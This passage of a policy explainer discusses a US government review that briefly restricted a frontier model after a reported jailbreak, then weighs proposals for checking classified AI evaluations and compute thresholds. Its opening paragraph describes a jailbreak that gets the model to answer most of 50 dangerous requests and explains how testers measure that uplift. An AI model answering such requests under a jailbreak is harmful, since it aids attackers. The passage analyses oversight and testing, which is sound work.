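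A claim like this is unusually easy to check. A tester can try the reported jailbreak on the model many times, then put the same requests to models that are already public. Suppose Fable 5 answers 40 of 50 dangerous requests with the jailbreak, and an older public model answers 38 without one. The jailbreak works, but Fable 5 gives an attacker little help beyond what the older model already offers. If the older model answers only five, the concern is much more serious. These tests require no secret information, though an intelligence analyst might know better which of the 50 answers a foreign hacker needs.

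CAISI was well placed to run such a check, and may have done part of it. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and the centre's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer reports that the evaluations had little apparent influence on the decision, and attributes the outcome to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Brennan Center says Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may have played a part, though allies of the administration denied this.

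The two sides negotiated in private. On 26 June the department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls, 18 days after imposing them. Meanwhile, the White House and Anthropic had begun work on a framework for judging how severe a model's flaws are. The senators asked for something similar in public. They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable weakness from a capability too dangerous to release, and whether they would treat companies with similar models alike.

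### Proposed checks and what they would cost

Most reform proposals accept that some of the testing must stay secret. They differ over who else should be able to check the work of the NSA Director, who both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it.

| Proposal | Who could check | What they could catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres | Outside specialists with clearances | Errors in the classified tests | Time and specialist staff |
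| Published criteria with classified details | Developers and the public | Unequal treatment of similar models | Developers could design models to fall just below a threshold |
| Unclassified summaries | The public | Long delays and unexplained restrictions | Work to separate out the secrets, and a risk of exposing companies' plans |
| Reports to congressional committees | Members of Congress and cleared staff | Abuse of power, and failures to report | Technical staff for the committees |
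| Draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Independent auditors and CAISI | Weak testing by developers | Public money, and the time Congress takes to pass a law |

The research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate some of these centres to assess frontier models. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud services for government use.

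Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources but considers the burden manageable, because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Time may be the harder problem, because if a centre needs ten days of a 30-day review, the NSA has only 20 left unless the two work in parallel.

The benefit depends on how independently the centre works. If the NSA misses 20% of serious errors and a centre using its own methods independently misses 20%, both will miss only 4%. If the centre just reruns the NSA's tests, it may make the same mistakes, and the share missed by both could stay near 20%. The centres also depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they have some reason not to embarrass it. The public would learn no more than it does now unless officials published the centres' conclusions.

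Published criteria would help developers more directly. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware, for which officials have long published technical limits while keeping their assessment methods secret. An AI developer could likewise know which hacking abilities would lead to a review without seeing the test questions. De Mooy also wants a written explanation for each decision, a right of appeal, and release by default if the review misses its deadline. That last rule would press the NSA to finish on time, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because the testers were short of staff.

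The simplest public criterion is the amount of computing used to train a model. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, but it measures danger poorly. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and fall below the American threshold. De Mooy therefore treats computing as a first screen, to use alongside tests of what a model can do.

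The EU also has a public legal basis for testing. Its AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so, according to RUSI. But the office is also a regulator, which makes companies reluctant to give it access.

Unclassified summaries would take fewer resources. De Mooy proposes publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, with prompt notice of any restriction and the reason for it. If the NSA reviewed only three models in a year, readers could probably work out which companies the figures described, so officials might have to consult those companies before publishing. Congress has already separated public material from classified material in a report. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models with almost 50 public pages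 and a separate classified annex.

Reports to congressional committees could contain more, since members can read classified material. A committee could ask whether the NSA had applied the same threshold to two rival companies, which no outside critic can do now. However, the committee would need cleared staff who understood the tests. If members found a classified error, they could press the NSA to correct it but couldn't tell the developer about it. De Mooy suggests that officials who fail to report should have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and that repeated failures should force Congress to decide whether to renew the scheme.

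The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require more openness from developers, as well as independent audits and security tests of frontier models. *AI Confidential*, from joebot.xyz, reports that it would also set aside $300 million for CAISI's testing, but this is a personal newsletter and a weak source for a budget figure. If the figure is right, that is 30 years of CAISI's current budget, and some of it could pay for cleared specialists. The newsletter attributes the draft to Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

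By December, Trahan had revised that bill, and other lawmakers had proposed two more. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that FRONTIER and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations to test models, while the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Those evaluators could see a developer's threat model as it took shape, but they would also need clearances and regular briefings from agencies such as the NSA and NNSA to correct it using classified knowledge. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which time a developer might have released several new models.

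The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor without a clearance can check that a company ran the tests it promised, recorded the results honestly and fixed the problems it found. But if the company has picked the wrong step as the bottleneck in its threat model, and the evidence for the right one is classified, the auditor will probably miss the mistake too.
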